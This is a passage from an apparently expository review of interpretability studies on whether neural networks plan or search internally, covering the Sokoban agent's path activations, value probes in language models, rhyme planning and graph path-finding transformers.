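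The numbers in the path channels don't measure expected reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so pushing a box along a 13-square path reduces it by at least 0.6 more than pushing it along a 7-square path. A true value function would give the longer path a lower score. The path channels contain no such penalty, yet the agent usually takes the shorter path.

The network prefers the shorter path because it usually finishes that path first. In the corridor picture, a path of 7 squares connects after three updates, and a path of 13 would need six. Once a path connects, its activations grow stronger and suppress the alternatives. No number in the path channels represents length.

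Taufeeque and colleagues separated length from speed in a level with one path of each of these lengths. They wrote both paths into the network's starting activations, almost complete, and varied how much was missing:

| Squares missing from the 13-square path | Squares missing from the 7-square path | Path the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When two squares were missing from each path, both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation because its last stretch was straight. With one more square missing, the longer path arrived too late. Neither path's length changed between trials, so length itself can't have decided the outcome. This is a single level with an artificial starting point, but the result is what the mechanism predicts.

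Activation strength is thus a proxy for whether a push belongs to a workable route. It takes almost no extra computation, since the same activations also store the route. It errs systematically, because it favours straight lines, and some directions over others when the routes are otherwise equal. It is still accurate enough in normal play because the first path to connect is usually the shortest.

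A researcher who looked only for expected reward would have missed this proxy. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's value output, which estimates future reward. Probes given the whole board explained more than 97% of that output's variation, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes given one square did worse and showed no separate values for different plans. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later work found that the network compares activation strengths at a single square, not predicted rewards for whole plans.

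The Sokoban network therefore passes the working test more clearly than the chess network does. Its path activations predict most box pushes 50 steps ahead, after nine layers of computation per move. A* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve a level, although it was finding the shortest solution and the network fails on about a quarter of medium levels. The network represents at least two directions for the same box, and it stops choosing between them without the inhibition. Extra ticks improve the plan, as the stronger version of the test requires.

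But the search is local, in that the network compares directions for one box at a time, and nobody has found a score in it for a complete solution. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a program evaluating whole solutions would reject immediately.

### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that their work therefore settles whether such mesa-optimizers exist. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must search for plans that serve an objective explicitly represented inside it. The evidence for search is good, because training produced a process that generates alternative paths, strengthens or weakens them according to where they lead, and acts on the strongest. The process's selection criterion also differs slightly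 from the training reward, since it leaves out the penalty for each step. This difference is harmless in Sokoban, where at worst the agent takes a longer route.

The weak point is the objective, which the DRC doesn't store separately from its search procedure. A route planner stores its destination separately, so you can enter a new one and the same procedure will find a way there. In the DRC, the same numbers represent a path and its score, and the same weights extend the path and spread the score. The network's preference for short paths is a side effect of the speed at which paths grow, and isn't stored anywhere.

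One can reply that the network does represent part of its objective separately. Eight of its channels mainly mark targets, though some also mark boxes or the agent, and paths grow backwards from the target squares. One could test this directly by marking an ordinary floor square as a target in those channels alone. If the agent then planned a route to that square and pushed a box there, this would show that the destination can be changed without changing the search.

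In the closest experiment from the 2024 study, the researchers trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box, then used it to try to redirect the agent. This worked 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several attempts. These low rates are discouraging but not decisive, because the probe may have found a by-product of the plan instead of its cause, as the probe for the agent's movements seems to have done.

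The network is therefore a mesa-optimizer if marked targets and a score that spreads from them are enough for an objective to be "explicitly represented". If the objective has to exist separately from the process that pursues it, the published evidence shows a learned search but does not yet show a mesa-optimizer.

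## Testing language models for value estimates and plans

Researchers can test whether a language model's activations contain an estimate of how its answer will turn out, or a representation of words it has yet to write, and whether either one affects what it writes next. Unlike with a game-playing network, they can't use the squares of a board to decide where to look for a plan.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. One forward pass gives probabilities for the next token. The model adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text. The text so far is therefore the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities are the policy. If a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a partial answer s is

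V(s) = E[reward | the model continues from s],

which is the chance that the model will finish correctly from there.

To estimate this chance, researchers let the model finish the answer many times. If 28 of 40 continuations are correct, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.07. At 500 tokens each, the continuations take 20,000 forward passes. If a probe can read nearly the same number from the activations of a single pass, it is a proxy that takes far less computation. The value depends on the model as well as the text, since a stronger model might correctly finish an answer that a weaker one would get wrong.

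### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for this value in individual *neurons*, meaning single numbers in a layer's output. They trained a small two-layer probe on one layer's activations using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one. They ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest. With only about 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted nearly as accurately whether the model would solve a problem. They call these remaining neurons *value neurons*.

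They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a problem the model solves gets a higher score than one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5. They took the readings before the model had written any of its answer, and averaged the results over four models and two sets of problems:

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all neurons | 0.60 |
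| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |

Question length predicts almost as well as the value neurons, and better than them on both sets for the smallest model. The value neurons' figures also come from whichever share of neurons worked best in each case. The probe may therefore rely on simple signs of difficulty. At the end of an answer, when all the model's reasoning was available, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

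To find out whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it normally solves 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random neurons, and of neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network matter most:

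| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The model clearly needs these neurons to do mathematics, but it might need them for a reason unrelated to value. Xu and colleagues name two confounds. Probes trained on different sampled answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with the few that always carry very large numbers. Zeroing those few could disrupt almost any computation. In layer 2, zeroing four known kinds of unusually influential components left accuracy between 65.8% and 76.0%, well above the 37.0% for value neurons. This is evidence against the second confound in that layer, but Xu and colleagues don't report the same check for layer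 5, where the damage was greatest. They describe the interventions as preliminary and mention an independent replication by Nell Watson without giving its results.

Xu and colleagues also found that zeroing value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but general damage to the model's writing could produce the same pattern, because factual answers are much shorter than mathematical ones. If zeroing the neurons ruined one token in 500, and one ruined token were enough to ruin an answer, 99% of five-token answers would be unaffected, but only 37% of 500-token answers would be.

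Zeroing a value neuron also removes the estimate and anything else the neuron encodes, rather than changing a high estimate to a low one. A more direct experiment would lower the estimate after a sound step and check whether the model abandons that line of reasoning.

### Programs that use the estimate

The same team trained a second probe to predict the temporal-difference error δ, which is how much each new paragraph changes the chance of success. They call the neurons that predict δ *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already looked for such errors inside Llama 3 70B.

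Xu and colleagues then had a program generate four possible next paragraphs, score each with this probe, keep the best, and repeat until the answer was complete. This solved 72.3% of MATH500 problems, averaged over three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose among the four at random. The result shows that the models' activations contain information that a search can use, but not that the models themselves search, because programmers wrote the search loop.

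Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use a similar reading to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a training program makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

A = R − b,

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, ideally the value of the problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, another success gives A = 0.1 and changes little. A success on a problem it solves 10% of the time gives A = 0.9.

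There are two common ways to find b. The training program can average the rewards of several answers to the same problem, or it can train a second network, called a critic, which is often as large as the model. The first method uses up answers that could have gone to other problems. With B answers in total and m for each problem, the variance of the training signal is

(Σ_w + mΣ_b) / B,

where Σ_w comes from differences between answers to the same problem and Σ_b from differences between problems. Reducing m from 8 to 2 cuts the second term to a quarter.

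Choi and colleagues replace the critic with a linear probe that takes as input the model's activations on the problem and on its reasoning, along with a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. The model writes two answers to each problem, and the probe computes the baseline for each answer from the other answer's activations. An answer's own activations might indicate whether it was right, so a probe using them could predict 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. That would make A zero every time, and the model would learn nothing.

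The probe matched or beat a separate critic at predicting success rates in many comparisons, and the method trained better models than DAPO, a strong method that averages eight answers. But the training program uses the estimate, so the method would work just as well if the model ignored the estimate when choosing each token.

### Right values and wrong actions

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the values in a model's activations with the actions it takes. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks.

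In the first task, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles. It can see only the four neighbouring cells, but each prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The models succeeded on 13% to 58% of the maps and often moved back and forth between the same cells. The second task, WebShop, simulates an online shop. The model searches for products, clicks on them, and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits the instructions.

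For the grid, Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal, treating unseen cells as free, so the correct value depends only on what the model has been told. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the shop, they used 40 continuations to estimate the value of clicking on a product, and trained a probe to predict which of two products was better.

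They compared the probes with two simple rules. On the grid, the rule was Manhattan distance, which ignores obstacles. When an obstacle made a detour necessary and Manhattan distance ranked the moves in the wrong order, the probe still ranked them correctly. In the shop, the rule ranked products by how many words they shared with the instructions, giving rarer words more weight. This is a strong baseline because a good match often uses the same words.

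The next table compares the highest-valued option according to the probe with the action the model preferred:

| Task and model | Probe right | Action right | Probe right, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% |
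| Shop, Qwen 32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% |

In 34.2% to 58.3% of grid states, the probe found the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. Leela's network similarly loses puzzle solutions that its earlier layers had found. The shop figures are harder to interpret because the 40 continuations give only a rough value for each product, and both products in a pair were ones the model might have clicked on.

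The grid result has a weakness too. Probes could also recover the known map from the activations, with 96% to 98% of cells correct in the two larger models, so the distance probe might do part of the calculation itself. Beating Manhattan distance doesn't rule this out, because Manhattan distance is a fixed rule and isn't trained. Bush and colleagues dealt with this problem in Sokoban by training the same kind of probe on the raw board. A comparable test here would train a linear probe on the map as listed in the prompt.

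### Two ways to push a value

If the model chose its actions by comparing these values, changing the values should change its choices. Luo and colleagues first made the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe output a higher value for one move and a lower value for another. This had little effect on the model's preference in any layer. Larger changes in the same direction worked in some layers, but without a consistent pattern across tasks.

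They then learned a different direction, from the way activations change when values change. On the grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one known cell was marked as free in one and blocked in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in activations, Δh, and the change in decoded values, Δv. They fitted a matrix B to minimise

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖²

plus a penalty on large entries in B. To raise a move's value, they added BΔv to the activations for the Δv they wanted. They call this method Natural Value Transport. It shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Random directions of the same size did not, and neither did versions of B with the correspondence scrambled.

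The two directions can differ. For example, suppose two activations, x and y, both rise by 1 whenever a move's value rises by 1. A probe can estimate the value from x alone. If the part of the network that chooses the move uses only y, pushing x changes the probe's estimate but not the choice. Pushing along the learned direction, (1, 1), changes both activations and therefore the choice.

The same example shows why the second method's success doesn't prove that the model chooses by value. In the prompts, y might stand for "the cell ahead is blocked". That fact affects the values, but the model could also use it in a fixed rule about blocked cells. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may change other things inside the model besides values.

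Finally, they let the probe pick the best action at each step and used the learned direction to push the model towards it. On 100 new grids, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Average rewards in the shop rose by 0.03 to 0.09. On the grid, the outside program also replaced moves off the board or into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, so some of the gain in success rate may come from these replacements. The improvement confirms that the decoded values are useful, but the program again had to apply them.

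### Rhymes chosen before the line

A plan can also be a target word that the model writes toward. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues trained a simpler replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million components called *features*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the *newline*, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the second line ended with a different word. The intervention worked only at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for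 a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

The words before the rhyme changed too. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, recount that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" is gone because the new ending doesn't need a comparison. This is good evidence of planning, since the representation of "rabbit" affects both the last word and the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either their replacement model missed some features or the original model doesn't always plan.

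Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the full experiment, because the model and the replacement are private. Several teams tested open models instead and got conflicting results.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. Without steering, one model continued a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that all these models plan, even those with a billion parameters.

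However, much of their steering acts on the last word of the first line. A model that improvises has to use that word to rhyme, so changing what is stored there would change the rhyme even if the model hadn't chosen a word in advance. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and models still produced the right rhyme more often than chance from what remained. But a model that looked up the rhyme halfway through the second line could also produce this result.

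In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism much like this. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features for the end of a line of poetry make it retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the stored sound, the largest models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words before the rhyme didn't make the new one any easier to reach. By their definition, the models plan forwards, because the stored sound causes the rhyme, but not backwards, because it doesn't shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

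The same models do plan one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" active before it writes "an". Zeroing those features makes "an" less likely. This effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze the features in between, so it can't come only from a direct link between the "accountant" features and "an".

### Information at the newline

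*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished the information stored at the newline from the information the model uses. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe on the newline's activations predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe on the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then patched activations between couplets with different rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the newline's activations at layer 33 gave the second line the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time. In the early layers, only copying the activations at the first line's last word had this effect. The rhyme information that the model relies on therefore moves from that word to the newline partway through the network, mostly through five attention heads.

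In every other model tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the newline's activations had almost no effect. A probe could find the rhyme in those activations, but the models used the last word of the first line instead. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of error from 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is far larger than this margin.

Jacopin tested four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a word at the newline strongly affected the start of the next line rather than its rhyme. In one model, the next line began with the added word in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme six words later was unaffected. The features came from public replacements for the models' layers, and Jacopin had selected them for the words they promote, so they might have missed a plan stored in another form. He therefore also copied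 all the activations at the newline between poems that differed only in the rhyming word. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since he estimates that his models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B uses the newline and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The Gemma result is also weaker than the one for Claude, because it shows that the model uses a rhyme sound stored at the newline, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found particular words there.

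### How far ahead, and how many branches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured planning without looking for particular words. They trained small language models on several tasks and compressed the activations into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between codes from different parts of the computation:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))].

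This is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. It is one bit if there are two equally likely codes and A always determines B.

To measure how far ahead a model plans, the researchers estimated the mutual information between its activations on the prompt and its final-layer activations for each token it later wrote. When the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth by the tenth token. When it had to find a path through a graph, the mutual information stayed high. For short paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second point than with the first, which is what one would expect if the model works backwards from the goal.

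They also tested whether a model keeps track of correct answers that it doesn't give. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems the model solved, they divided the information its activations held about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy:

| Training method | Short paths, ratio | Short paths, accuracy | Long paths, ratio | Long paths, accuracy |
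|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model treats the unused path like the decoy. The high ratios for short paths suggest that it represents both correct paths before writing either. But this evidence is correlational, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change the information about one path to see whether the model switched to the other. A network that marks every point connected to the goal would also retain information about both paths, even if it then picked one by a fixed rule.

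### Which conditions the studies meet

None of these studies shows a language model meeting all four conditions of the working test:

| Evidence | Predicts a longer computation | Less work | At least two alternatives | Choice depends on comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | moderately well | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Grid values | yes | no | yes | not shown |
| Shop values | for about 80% of pairs | yes | yes | not shown |
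| Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes | sometimes | partly |
| Rhyme at the newline in Gemma-3-27B | yes | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Unused paths in small models | partly | not measured | yes | not tested |

The grid values fail the second condition because an ordinary program can find the shortest paths through 25 cells in a few hundred operations, while a forward pass of even the smaller Qwen model takes billions. In the shop, one forward pass does save computation because it replaces 40 continuations.

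The values in both tasks don't meet the fourth condition. If the model would take the same action with the values erased or reversed, they don't explain its choice, however accurate they are. The model often takes the best action, so the values may affect some choices, but a fixed rule would also be right some of the time. Pushing along the probe's direction, the most direct test of the values the probe had found, had little effect.

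The rhymes come closer, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate words active at once, and suppressing one led it to write a line that ended in the other. But a planned word predicts the end of the line because it causes that ending, and it isn't an estimate of how good the line will be. Activations in the Sokoban network rise or fall according to whether a path reaches a target, but nobody has shown that the activation for a candidate such as "rabbit" changes according to how well a line ending in that word would work. The model may have recalled two words that rhyme with "grab it" and kept the more active one.

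### Search written out in text

A language model can also search in the text it writes before its answer. It might try one approach to a problem, write that the approach leads to a contradiction, and try another. If that written conclusion causes the switch, the model is searching across hundreds or thousands of forward passes, using the text as memory, and no single pass has to search. Writing the steps down also gets around the limits that *The Depth Ceiling* found for a single pass.

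A researcher therefore has to say whether a test concerns a single forward pass or written reasoning. Luo and colleagues read the values before the model wrote anything, and their prompts didn't ask for reasoning, so their result concerns what the model has computed by the end of the prompt. It doesn't show that a model that reasons at length would make the same mistakes. The value neurons link the two, because their activity in one pass predicts whether the written reasoning will succeed.

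Such a reading could also help control a written search. Xu and colleagues show a dopamine neuron whose activation drops when the model makes a logical error. If the drop causes the model to go back and try something else, an internal value estimate is guiding a search in text. Otherwise, the neuron only registers the error. One could test this by forcing the drop after a correct step, preventing it after a wrong one, and counting how often the model backtracks.

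## Ruling out heuristic rules without search

Many heuristic rules, each responding to a few features of the current input, together can produce behaviour that looks planned. A chess network might learn one rule for knight sacrifices next to the king, another for rooks on open files, and thousands more. It could then find moves that a player would normally find by looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* dropped puzzles that a weaker network solves. This made heuristic rules a less likely explanation for Leela's play but didn't rule them out.

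Rules and search lead to different predictions:

| Test | Heuristic rules | Search |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | Accuracy drops where the features no longer go with the right answer | Accuracy holds if the task still works the same way |
| Longer problems | Accuracy drops beyond the patterns seen in training | Accuracy holds up to a limit set by layers or computing steps |
| Removing a component | Damages mainly the inputs that one rule covers | Damages every problem that needs that step |
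| Changing the evaluation of one option | No consistent effect | The choice moves towards or away from that option |

These differences aren't absolute, since a program that searches can also fail on a new layout if its evaluations are wrong there, as KataGo's were for looped groups.

### Arithmetic and Othello

Arithmetic has well-known algorithms, such as adding column by column and carrying. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether four language models use such algorithms. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other calculations, one component at a time, to find the components that affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, those components accounted for 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything else with average activations. In the middle and late layers, about 200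 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Together, several such neurons can single out an answer that none could alone. For example, if one adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8, only 158 gets all three points.

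A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this sort. Nikankin and colleagues then zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fit the rule, and it fell less on other problems. One would expect this difference if the models used a collection of rules. However, these models process 226 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method awkward. Nikankin and colleagues say models that process each digit separately might work differently.

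They also point to similar findings about Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. Altogether, 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal. Researchers checked which neurons activate exactly when one of the patterns for a particular move is on the board. Neurons in just three layers detected 75% of the patterns almost perfectly.

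Other neurons help work out who owns each piece. One applies the rule "if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The network doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, whereas an ordinary Othello program would use one procedure for every square. The researchers could not rule out that a more compact algorithm operates alongside the rules.

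These studies show that high accuracy on a task with a simple algorithm is poor evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. Neither task requires search, though, so the studies don't show that game-playing networks choose good moves by rules.

### Guessing the first step

Path-finding puzzles let researchers compare a network with algorithms they already know. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used graphs in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The network receives a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. For example, take these two paths, with 8 as the goal:

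```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 2 → 8
```

In standard training, the network predicts each point given the correct points before it. To predict 2, it only has to look up the one connection that leaves 5. It can predict 8 the same way. Only the choice between 3 and 5 depends on where the paths end, and standard training does very little to teach the network that choice.

The networks learned to follow connections but guessed the first step. With d paths to choose from, they solved about 1/d of new problems, even after training on 200,000 examples. To confirm that the networks used this shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step and checked whether they followed that path to its end, whatever the goal was. They did so nearly 100% of the time, except on graphs with many paths. Training on reversed paths worked much better, because only one connection leads back from each point.

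Bachmann and Nagarajan saw this as a warning about next-token training on any task that needs look-ahead. Later results narrow the warning considerably. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let transformers learn the task on small graphs, such as hiding some of the earlier points during training, mixing path lengths, or using points in the middle of a path as goals. These changes all let the network practice shorter versions of the same problem, but none worked reliably on larger graphs.

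Frydenlund also argues that planning isn't the hard part. In one experiment, the networks first had to match the beginning of every path with its end, which involves no choice between paths. They could list the beginnings and ends but usually couldn't connect them, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task.

Changing what the network predicts can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict one extra token ahead. This raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two paths of five points. In a simplified two-layer network, they found that the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the point before it. The extra token usually helped on branching trees too, where following the previous point no longer reveals the answer.

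The improvement depends on how the network is trained. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted several tokens ahead still failed on graphs with five paths of length five. Only a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all.

Failure on this task can therefore come from the training method and doesn't show that transformers can't search. A network can also succeed without searching, by tracing the only path back from the goal. Huang and colleagues' results on logic puzzles are more suggestive of search, because the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition on a list, and there is no single path to trace back. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when networks predicted seven tokens ahead. But the researchers analyzed the mechanism only for path-finding.

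### An algorithm with a rule to fall back on

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that learned to find the path from the root of a 16-point tree to a chosen end point by tracing it backwards. The network has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The first layer links each point to its parent, and each later layer moves one step up from the goal, so the network can cover five steps.

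Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation from one input with an activation from another that should carry the same information. If their account is right, the output of the attention head in layer 4 encodes the point three steps above the goal. Swapping that output between two trees with the same point in that position should then make no difference, even if the trees are otherwise different. When they swapped the outputs, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Rules that depended on other features of the tree would probably have given wrong answers after the swap.

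On longer paths, the network traces several sections in parallel and joins them. It also uses a heuristic rule of preferring children that have children of their own. When the goal is more than one step away, this rule never excludes the right child, because that child must have children to lead to the goal. If the other child has none, the rule is enough to choose correctly. So whether this network uses an algorithm or a heuristic rule depends partly on how far away the goal is.

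Even the algorithm isn't search in the sense used here, because each node in a tree has only one parent. Ma and Sojoudi make the same point about research on trees in general, and note that graphs with branches, loops and dead ends are much harder.

### How training data decide between them

The same network design can learn either a rule or an algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a graph are connected by a path. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 points, but they got almost no graphs completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points.

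Ye and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a rule that two points are probably connected if both have many connections. The rule works well on random graphs. On the two chains, every point except the ends has two connections, so the number of connections doesn't show which chain a point belongs to.

The network had enough layers to handle the chains. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers, and the ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart. But too many training graphs contained longer distances. The algorithm can't solve those cases, so training on them reinforces only the rule. When the researchers removed those graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm. Adding harder problems to prevent shortcuts can therefore encourage them if the problems are beyond what the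 network can compute.

Failure on longer problems is also weaker evidence of heuristic rules than it seems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a network trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but not longer ones. Its layers often combined smaller sets of reachable points than they could have, because the training problems never required larger ones. Networks that wrote out a search one move at a time needed fewer layers, but they still had trouble learning to search larger graphs.

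### A test on six points

The small graph below gives different answers for a heuristic rule and for look-ahead. The network starts at S and has to choose A or B:

```
S → A → C
S → B → D
    B → E
```

A two-step look-ahead lists where A and B lead and chooses whichever leads to the goal. One rival rule is to choose the point with more outgoing connections, which is always B. Another is to choose whichever point comes first in the prompt's list of connections. In the rewired version, C and D swap places, so A leads to D, and B leads to C and E.

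| Graph | Listed first | Goal | Look-ahead | Most connections | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | D | B | B | A |
| Original | A | C | A | B | A |
| Original | B | C | A | B | B |
| Rewired | A | C | B | B | A |

If you choose the goal at random from C, D and E, the rule about connections is right two-thirds of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing the second and fourth rows is informative because they differ only in what A and B lead to. Look-ahead switches from A to B, while a rule that uses only the list order, the connections from S and the number of connections at A and B must give the same answer both times. A network that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. With ten pairs of graphs, each with new random labels, its chance of getting everything right is about one in a million.

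A network could still pass by finding the connection that ends at C and going to the point where it begins. Adding a point X that leads to C but can't be reached from S tests for this. A network that traces only one connection backwards will sometimes arrive at X and have no basis for choosing between A and B. A network that checks both X and A, and eliminates X because S doesn't lead there, is searching backwards from C.

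We can't tell from the outputs whether the network compares A with B, so the last step is to intervene on its activations. If the network stores what A and B lead to in separate activations, we can run it on the original graph with C as the goal and replace only B's activations with those from the rewired graph. Both options now appear to lead to C. A network that compares them should become less confident in A, unless it always breaks ties in favor of A. A network that follows the rule "choose A if it leads to the goal, otherwise B" will be as confident as before. If we replace only A's activations instead, neither option appears to lead to C. The network that compares them should then be unsure, while the one that follows the rule should choose B.

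### Errors that lead to a wrong verdict

A probe may do the computing itself. If so, it should do about as well on the raw input, on an untrained network or on layers too early to contain the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues' probes passed the early-layer check. A probe for the children of the current point had an F1 score of 0% after the fourth layer, 48% after the fifth and 98% after the sixth. Each was the same kind of linear probe, so the improvement must come from the network's layers.

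A probe may also find a feature that merely correlates with the intended one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction then tends to leave the network's choice unchanged, and the probe gives wrong answers when the two features differ. On the six-point graph, a probe for "the option that leads to the goal" could be right two-thirds of the time by detecting which point has more connections, but it would always be wrong when the goal is C.

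If the inputs are too easy, a simple rule scores about as well as the network. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) describes grids on which a network can tell whether a path exists by comparing positions. For example, if every connection goes one step right or up, you can tell without following any path that (4,5) is reachable from (2,3), because both coordinates increase. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for problems on which the obvious rules fail. Tracing the computation can also expose a shortcut, as *MINAR* (2026) did in a network trained to carry out two graph algorithms in parallel.

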